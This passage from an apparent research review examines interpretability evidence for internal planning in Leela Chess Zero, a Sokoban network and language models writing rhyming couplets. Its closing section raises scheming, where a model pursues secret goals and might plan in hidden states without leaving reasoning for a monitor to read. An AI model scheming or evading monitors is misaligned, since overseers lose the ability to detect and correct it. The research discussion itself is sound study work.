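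The score is the most important part and the hardest to find. The final probability of "like" depends on both how common the word is and how well it leads to "rabbit", and a scorer should represent the second quantity separately. In the invented example, the score would be 0.4 for "like" and 0.05 for "a", a ratio of eight to one. Researchers could then change the poem's style so that "like" became rarer but still led to "rabbit" just as well. The model's probability for "like" should fall, while the eight-to-one ratio should stay the same. To show that the model uses this score, they would also have to alter it directly and check that the model's choice changes accordingly.

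Swapping the target can help show whether a model scores candidate words against the target or only produces words associated with it. If the model scores candidates, the same components should take in the new target, give the same candidates new scores, and pass those scores to the same later step. If "rabbit" instead activates one set of words and "habit" another, with no step that compares them, association is the simpler explanation. A change in the written words isn't enough to distinguish the two, because both kinds of model would produce it. Targets that rarely appear at the end of a line would make the test stronger, since the model is less likely to have learned associations for them.

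Researchers could tell a target from a forecast by forcing the model to write a wrong word. Suppose they make it write "a" after "His hunger was", which in the invented example makes "habit" six times as likely as "rabbit". A good forecast should then favor "habit". A model that held "rabbit" as its target would instead favor another phrase ending in "rabbit", such as "a match for any rabbit". Researchers would have to check what the model writes and its hidden states after the forced word, because the states at the line break come before that word and would contain "rabbit" whether it was a target or a forecast.

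A return to "rabbit" wouldn't prove that the model had scored its options, because a mechanism that only corrects deviations, as a thermostat does, could also bring the line back to that word. A switch to "habit" wouldn't prove that "rabbit" had been only a forecast, either. If the standard is the rhyme sound, a sensible planner would drop a word that had become hard to reach and choose an easier one that still rhymes.

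## What does internal look-ahead look like in networks that play games?

Networks that play chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban clearly represent future moves and act on them, but the evidence that they score alternative moves is much weaker. Planning is easier to test for in games than in text. A chess puzzle usually has a single winning move, and chess programs can work out the best moves after it, so researchers know in advance what a plan should contain. The rules also define success, so researchers know what a score for a move should measure. In text, many different lines could follow "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," so researchers can't say in advance what a plan for the next line would contain.

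### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search and studied the network alone. The network takes in one position and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer, like most language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Its hidden states correspond to the 64 squares of the board instead of to tokens.

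Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They dropped the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve those, and the ones Leela itself got wrong, because the researchers wouldn't know which moves to look for inside it. This left about 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its hidden state at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, although no piece lands on h4 until the third move.

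The researchers tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied hidden states from the altered board into the original run, one square and layer at a time. In layer 10, replacing the state at the third move's destination lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. The changed square and the first move's destination also matter, as expected. Among the other 61 squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

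One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting that attention weight to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. A "knight head", for example, attends to squares a knight's move away. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from attending to the third move's destination, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. These heads probably help Leela work out what the piece could do from that square.

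Finally, a probe given the destination of the first move predicted the destination of the third with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. A random network is a fairly weak baseline, since training makes many kinds of information about the board easier to extract. But together, the probe and patching results are strong evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they didn't test whether Leela compares several.

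### Does Leela compare different lines?

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for moves further ahead and found traces of the fifth move and weaker traces of the seventh. The effects varied a lot between types of puzzle. For instance, the head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. Cruz says he can't definitively tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

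He also collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela chose about half the time. Patching the third-move square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. Both lines therefore affect the same decision, which is some evidence that Leela compares them. However, Leela's probabilities have to add up to 1, so weakening one move makes the other more likely. Leela could build up support for each move separately and weigh them against each other only at its output step. The layer-12 head did seem to handle the two lines independently.

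To show that Leela scores lines, researchers would need to find a rating of where each line leads that is separate from Leela's general tendency to play that kind of move. That tendency can be strong, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They used the logit lens to read Leela's preferred move after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer, but another move had overtaken it by the final layer.

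Look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles. The future squares mattered in much the same way as in solved puzzles, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved ones. But 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quiet move in the end. When the researchers steered it to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of them. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, although Leela failed 129 puzzles it had previously solved. The future line therefore seems to be one influence on Leela's choice, and a preference for safe play can outweigh it.

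Leela has a second output, the value head, which scores a position by estimating the result of the game. Sandmann and colleagues ran it separately on the position after the correct move and the position after Leela's chosen move, and found that the correct move scored higher in 97% of these puzzles. But nobody has shown that Leela makes this comparison internally when choosing a move, and in that 97% it chose the move with the lower score.

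### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the level unsolvable. Several groups have studied a small network that runs its three layers three times before every move and keeps its hidden state from one move to the next. It learned the game through reinforcement learning, with rewards of 10 for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and a penalty of 0.1 per step. The network is model-free, meaning it has no built-in simulator of the game to plan with.

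In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the network of an agent that plays a box-pushing game. For each square, the probes predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. The predicted directions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and in one example an attractive but blocked route was replaced by a longer one. Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on them. The probe results are evidence that the agent forms plans. The researchers could also steer the agent by editing the routes represented in its network, which is evidence that it acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates plans comes mainly from examples like the blocked route.

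Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on harder levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance. When they rewrote the direction for a box in the hidden state, the agent followed the new direction 49% of the time. The rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if at least one worked without obviously ruining the level.

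Giving the network six rounds of thinking time before its first move made these plans longer and more accurate, and raised its success rate by 4.7%. Without it, the agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level, despite the penalty for each step. Its plans are worse than usual when it starts to circle, and they improve faster than usual while it circles. The extra thinking time removed about 75% of these early circles, so most of them probably serve to give the network time to plan.

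A network may be able to improve its plans without comparing them. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the separate values that a search would assign to different plans, and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network they studied doesn't search.

### How a route grows, and how the network drops it

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, examines the network in more detail. The network has 96 channels, each of which is a map with one number per square. In a "box right" channel, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box there to the right. The researchers identified 59 channels that hold such routes for boxes or for the agent. When they erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they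 did the same to the other 37.

The network updates the channels with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. A route develops as follows:

1. **Start.** Kernels that detect boxes and targets activate a few squares next to them. Routes therefore start at both ends.
2. **Extension.** Plan-extension kernels pass the activation on to the next square in the same direction. Weaker kernels pass it to the channel for another direction, so the route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.
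3. **Stopping.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation, which keeps the route from running through them.
4. **Backtracking.** The same extension kernels carry the negative activation back along the route. This weakens the route and lets an alternative grow from an earlier square.
5. **Choice.** If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

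The researchers tested backtracking on a level where a route ran into a wall. When they forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network kept the route and drew it through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change prevented a route from weakening in 85% of cases for channels that store distant moves, and in 49% for channels that store moves due soon.

A small example shows how the final choice works. By the end of training, the weights from a direction's channel to itself averaged about 0.5, and those between different directions about −0.2. Suppose that "down" has an activation of 0.6 on the box's square and "right" has 0.5. Ignoring all other inputs, the next update gives

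down: 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.20

right: 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.13.

The lead of "down" has grown from 20% to about 54%, and further updates will soon eliminate "right". When the researchers removed the connections between two such directions, both routes stayed active.

This is the clearest evidence of a comparison in any of these networks, because the network represents the alternatives at the same time and a known mechanism picks one. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and compare the activations to a value function, which estimates how much reward an action will lead to. Targets produce positive activation, obstacles produce negative activation, and the network selects the route with the strongest activation. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

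But the activations are a poor measure of reward. Every step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a shorter route should score higher. The researchers gave the network two unfinished routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. The network normally prefers short routes mainly because they connect first, rather than because it assesses finished plans.

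The network therefore compares routes using a crude score that depends on the target. This isn't quite the explicit objective that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, since the rule that boxes belong on targets seems to be built into the kernels that start and extend routes. The 2024 study could easily have missed this kind of score because its value probe learned to predict the network's estimate of total future reward, which the network doesn't use to choose between routes.

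The researchers found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks they trained separately, so the result isn't specific to one training run. They can't explain what triggers the network to switch from one box to another, and they studied only one architecture and one game.

### Differences from language models

The goal in each of these games is fixed. In Sokoban, the targets are in different places in each level, but the player always has to push boxes onto them, so training can build that goal into the weights. A language model has to infer from the text whether to rhyme, and with what. It would need to set a new goal for each couplet, and the game results don't show that a network can do that.

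Training also favours look-ahead more strongly in games than in language modelling. The Sokoban network plays its own moves and loses reward if an early push ruins the level. Leela's network learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's search, so its training targets already reflected comparisons between many lines of play. Pretraining gives a language model less incentive to prepare for later tokens, because of teacher forcing. Jenner and colleagues warn that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

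The Sokoban network can also revise a stored plan in place, over several rounds of computation per move. A language model can't go back and change its hidden state at a line break, although it can form a new plan at a later token. But a network can represent a distant future without repeated computation. Leela makes a single pass per move, and Taufeeque and colleagues found plans of similar quality in a Sokoban network without memory between moves. That network built up its plan across its layers, as a language model would have to within a single token, but it solved fewer of the harder levels.

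Plans are also easier to find in networks that play games. A future chess move has a destination on the board, and Leela has a hidden state for that square from the start. In a language model, a future word has no position until the model reaches it, so researchers have to guess which earlier token's hidden state might contain information about it. Failing to find a plan is therefore weaker evidence that none exists in a language model than in Leela.

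## Do planned words in language models serve as a standard for choosing?

A planned word can steer the words before it, but nobody has yet shown that a language model scores candidate words against it. The four signs of an evaluation criterion are rival candidates, a score for each, a ranking that changes with the target, and a return to the target after a wrong word. The evidence varies a lot between these signs.

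### Rival candidates in small route-finding models

In the carrot couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" are both active at the line break, so Claude 3.5 Haiku represents at least two candidates there. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for unused alternatives more systematically. They trained small models with the GPT-3 Small architecture on tasks where they knew every correct answer.

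They wanted a measure that didn't involve training a probe to predict the answer, since a probe may learn the task itself. They therefore trained an auxiliary network to compress a model's hidden states into a single code from a fixed list and to reconstruct the states from it. In one task, this reduced about 590,000 numbers to one of 256 codes. They then counted how often each code *a* for the hidden states occurred together with each code *b* for something else, such as a route. The mutual information is

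*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of codes. Because the compression discards so much, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues only compare these values with each other and don't treat any single value as a measure of planning.

The first experiment measured how far ahead the information reaches in a set of models that had learned an artificial grammar with sentences of 16 to 67 tokens. Hidden states from the start of a sentence were most informative about the model's next choice of token, and only about a fifth as informative about its choice ten tokens later. A model more than twice as large showed the same rapid decline.

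The other models had to write a route through a graph from node 1 to node 2, using a prompt that listed the graph's connections in random order. The short routes had two intermediate nodes and the long ones had four. In the short puzzles, hidden states from before the answer were more informative about the second intermediate node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

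Every puzzle had two correct routes that shared no nodes except the start and the goal. It also had decoys, routes of the same length that never reached the goal. For the puzzles a model solved, the researchers calculated

*I*(hidden states; the correct route it didn't write) / *I*(hidden states; a decoy).

A ratio above 1 means that the hidden states contain more information about the unused correct route than about a wrong one.

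| Training | Short routes: ratio | Short routes: solved | Long routes: ratio | Long routes: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Next two tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

The short-route ratios are clear evidence that the models represent the unused route in some form, but they don't show that the models compare the two routes. Both routes counted as correct in training, so the best prediction for the first step gives about half the probability to each. That prediction alone requires the hidden states to contain both first nodes. The representation of the unused route may therefore be little more than the second most likely next token, which any language model has.

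The long-route result is weaker. A model that picked one of the three long routes at random and followed it would be right two-thirds of the time. Side branches make the routes harder to follow, so a guesser would do somewhat worse, but a 60% success rate is still poor evidence that the next-token model had worked out the route. The ratio of 1.45 could also come from the last node before the goal, which appears right next to the goal in the list of connections. A decoy has no such node. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues averaged the information over the individual nodes of long routes, so that one node could raise the whole ratio. They compressed short routes into single codes, so the drop from 7.60 to 1.45 doesn't measure how much information fades with length.

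These models may also differ from general ones. Each route-finding model trained on 16 million puzzles of a single kind, always with the same start and goal, so its weights could specialise in finding node 2. A general model has to infer its goal from the text, and couplets make up a far smaller share of its training data. The researchers didn't measure unused alternatives in ordinary text, and in the grammar task, which most resembles ordinary text, the models held little information about tokens far ahead. They also didn't change the hidden states, so they can't tell whether the information about the unused route affects the answer.

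### A rejected route in a general model

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for alternatives in Gemma-4-31B-it, a general chat model. His prompts describe two branches, A and B, each a chain of arbitrarily labeled states ending in a reward. The model answers with the letter of the better branch. He chose Gemma because it solved all 60 easy test cases and 48 of 60 harder ones, while three other models, including Qwen3-32B, did only slightly better than chance on the easy ones.

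He fixed his method and his criterion for success in advance. A probe used the hidden state just before the answer to pick, from six labels, the second state on the branch the model rejected. It counted as correct only if it picked the right label on two related versions of the same puzzle, which would happen about 3% of the time by chance. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs. A simple predictor that used features of the prompt's text and the model's answer, but no hidden states, succeeded on 19.5%.

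Sion later found that this probe couldn't reliably identify a label on the chosen branch even when the label was printed in the prompt. The probe had represented each label by a fixed vector that ignored the context, so the failure was evidence about the probe rather than Gemma. When he used the hidden states from the positions where each label appears in the prompt, accuracy on pairs rose to about 69%.

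However, elimination could also explain this result. Each puzzle had only two second states, one on each branch, so a probe that identifies the one on the chosen branch can find the other without any information about the rejected branch. Sion tested this by predicting the chosen state and then taking the other one. This method scored 82%, better than the probe.

He then designed matched pairs of worlds to rule out elimination. The rejected branch now split into two continuations, one leading to the reward and the other to a dead end, and the second world in each pair swapped them. The chosen branch and all the labels stayed the same. In the main condition, the labels came before the lines that differed, so the labels' hidden states were identical in both worlds. A probe that used only those states and the model's choice would give the same answer in both worlds and could be right in only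 one.

In this condition, the probe identified the rewarded continuation 52.1% of the time (95% interval 48.0% to 55.7%), compared with 50% for guessing. The same probe passed its checks on the chosen branch, where it identified a label among twelve candidates 88.6% of the time and the continuation 75.6% of the time. When the differing lines came before the labels, its accuracy on the rejected branch was 70.3%, but the labels' own hidden states could then carry some of the information.

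Sion warns that the 52.1% doesn't show that the representation is absent. He tested one model with one type of probe, and the matched-world analysis was exploratory. He could also have missed a small effect. He estimates that even a new test with about 600 groups of puzzles would have had only a 35% chance of detecting an advantage of two percentage points.

The test also doesn't rule out that Gemma compares the branches. Choosing between A and B requires the value of each branch, but not the states that lead to the reward. The rejected branch leads to the same reward across the matched worlds, so a model that compared the two rewards without storing the route would produce Sion's result.

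### Does anything score the candidates?

The main reason to suspect scoring is that models can write towards a planned word quite flexibly. Haiku can represent two candidate rhymes at once, and injecting a word can change a whole line. When Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" after a first line about boxes of books, Haiku wrote "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit." Few texts can have connected books to rabbits in this way, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the connection. It might have made one by favouring words that fit both the books and the rabbit.

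But association would explain this line at least as well. "Hop" and "bounce" are among the first words "rabbit" brings to mind. A model that only made rabbit-related words more likely while it wrote about books could produce the same line, without comparing "hop" with anything else.

The "green" injections are evidence against the idea that the model scores possible endings by their rhyme. Haiku ended its lines with the injected word in 70% of cases, although "green" doesn't rhyme with the first lines the researchers show. If the model scored endings this way, it should have chosen almost any rhyming word over "green", unless the injection was strong enough to override the score. The model probably doesn't check a stored ending against the rhyme. It could still choose the earlier words by how well they lead to "green", and "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green" leads to that word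 quite naturally.

No one has isolated the score itself, which might measure, for example, how well "like" leads to "rabbit" regardless of how common "like" is. The closest evidence may come from the choice between "a" and "an" in Qwen3. Hanna and Ameisen measured how much of the influence on the article passes through features for the planned noun. The share tended to be larger when a model correctly wrote "an", but it was never large. They think much of the remaining influence comes from general article features that promote "a" and "an" alike.

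This roughly resembles scoring, since one part of the model promotes both articles and another, which depends on "accountant", favours "an". But the choice is simple enough that a fixed association between "accountant" and "an" could produce the same result. A line of poetry would be a better place to look for scoring, because it has too many possible combinations of words and endings for a separate rule to cover each one.

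In Sion's puzzles, a linear probe could read what he calls the reward gap, presumably the difference between the two branches' rewards, quite accurately from Gemma's hidden states. This is another hint, because a model that compared the branches would need something like this quantity. However, the prompt states the rewards, and Sion didn't alter the represented gap to see whether the model's choice would change.

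Failing to find a score is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Taufeeque and colleagues found the competition between routes in the Sokoban network only after they worked out what the network's weights do. Nobody has analysed a planned word in a language model in that much detail. Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires an agent to evaluate its plans, and no one has yet shown that a language model does this when it writes a couplet.

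### Changing the target

The evidence that the target affects the earlier words is much better. In Haiku, and in Maar and colleagues' tests on Gemma2 9B, changing the planned ending also changed the words leading up to it, and the new words suited the new ending.

A scoring model would respond like this, but so would a model that retrieves suitable words without comparing them. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Haiku represents "Texas" as an intermediate step before answering "Austin", and when the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The later steps evidently used the new state to produce its capital. But looking up a capital doesn't require the model to compare Austin with Sacramento, and "rabbit" could similarly lead to "like a starving" without any comparison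 between alternatives.

The stronger test described earlier keeps the candidate words fixed while the target changes. It requires an estimate of how likely each word is to lead to each ending. Researchers could get this estimate by sampling many continuations from each word, and then look for model components that encode those probabilities.

Very small models may not have a planned word that guides the words before it. When Jacopin injected a word while such models wrote a whole line, it was the first word in 1,540 of the 1,545 lines in which it appeared, so those lines had no earlier words for it to guide.

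### Forcing a wrong word

If a planned word is a target, it should be more likely to persist after an unhelpful word than if it is only a forecast. None of the main couplet studies seems to have tested this by forcing an unexpected word into the middle of a line. Hanna and Ameisen's test comes closest. It used lines that Qwen3 models had written towards a different rhyme, and the models still returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. That would fit a persistent target for the rhyme sound, but the models could also retrieve the sound again from the first line.

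Their subtraction task is closer to the right experiment, because they put a wrong verb directly before the planned number. The 14B model, which normally plans the number, tended to change it to fit the wrong verb, as we would expect if the plan were a forecast. But grammar may have affected the choice more than arithmetic did. And Gemma3 27B kept its number in Maar and colleagues' version of this test.

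For a couplet, researchers could combine a forced word with an injection of "rabbit" at the line break. If "rabbit" is a forecast, the forced word *a* should count as evidence about the ending. By Bayes' rule,

odds of "rabbit" over "habit" after *a* = odds before *a* × *p*(*a* | "rabbit") / *p*(*a* | "habit").

In the invented example from earlier, the word "a" follows "His hunger was" in 23% of lines that end in "rabbit" and 97% of lines that end in "habit". Suppose the injection makes "rabbit" four times as likely as "habit". Forcing the model to write "a" should then bring the odds of "rabbit" over "habit" down to about even, since 4 × 0.23/0.97 ≈ 0.95. If "rabbit" were a target, the odds should stay much closer to four to one.

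In a real experiment, researchers could estimate these percentages from lines the model wrote without forced words. They would also need to force words that are equally surprising but fit both endings equally well, in case surprise alone disrupts the plan. After the forced word, they would have to block attention to the first line. Otherwise, the model could work out "rabbit" again from the carrot and the rhyme.

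### The model's own text and other people's

A planned word should also appear when the model reads someone else's poem if it is part of a forecast, but should matter mainly when the model chooses the words if it is a standard for choosing. The couplet studies don't seem to compare these situations, although chat models make the comparison fairly easy. Researchers could put a whole couplet in the user's message in one test, and in another give only the first line and ask the model for the second. In both tests, they would measure the "rabbit" features at the line break and alter them to see how the model's predictions for the following words change.

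If the results were the same, the planned word would probably be part of how the model predicts any text. It could still be a standard for choosing, because the model might predict another poet by running the procedure it uses for its own poems. To help distinguish predicting from choosing, a prompt could include several couplets by a poet who ends every second line with a colour, whether or not it rhymes. After the carrot line, the model's prediction for this poet should favour "orange" or "green". If the researchers then ask the model for its own ending, the planned word should change to "rabbit".

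Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme at the line break even in models without chat training, so a model can store a rhyme for later without being trained to write in a voice of its own. This indirect evidence makes the forecast interpretation a little more plausible.

### From planned words to goals

Even if "rabbit" were a full evaluation criterion, it would be a target for only one line. It matters for about six tokens, and there is no evidence that it influences anything afterwards. The rhyme feature in Gemma2 9B, for instance, is already inactive at the line break that ends the couplet. A lasting aim would have to influence many different texts and help select short-term targets such as "rabbit". The couplet experiments don't test for such an aim.

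Researchers who find an outcome represented in a network would still need to trace how later steps use it before calling it a goal, because the same features can promote a final answer or provide an intermediate step. When Haiku completes `(4 + 5) * 3 ==`, for example, the features for 4 + 5 push it towards writing "9", but they also supply the 9 that it multiplies by 3 to get 27.

A planned word is also unusually easy to trace, because it eventually appears in the text and an attribution graph can start there. A hidden goal might never produce a single word that reveals it, so Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a direction in the hidden states that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion. Researchers could find this direction with a probe or by comparing average hidden states, then trace what contributed to it. Hanna and Ameisen note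 that little work of this kind exists.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a way to look for longer plans in a language-model agent that has to reach a goal on a grid. The researchers train a decoder on 3,000 routes to recover the agent's planned moves from its hidden states, both before and after the agent reasons in writing. They try to limit how much planning the decoder can do by itself. However, the method recovers a route, and the researchers already know the goal because they set it. If the goal were hidden, several aims could fit the same route, just as an agent that presses a button could be aiming to press buttons or to turn on a lamp.

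Interest in planned words comes partly from concern about scheming, in which a model works towards secret goals. Researchers have induced scheming in experiments and caught it by reading the models' written reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model that can plan in its hidden states might scheme without leaving anything for a monitor to read.

Their own results give little sign of such an ability. Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters rarely planned several tokens ahead, and none of the tasks involved a secret goal. Scheming would require an aim that outlasts a single sentence and plans that span many steps, which is very different from choosing "an" because "accountant" comes next. But planning improved with model size, so they recommend monitoring it as models grow. That seems sensible, since results at 14 billion parameters are weak evidence about much larger models. However,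 monitoring would be difficult at present, because tracing features requires transcoders, and few open ones exist for large models.
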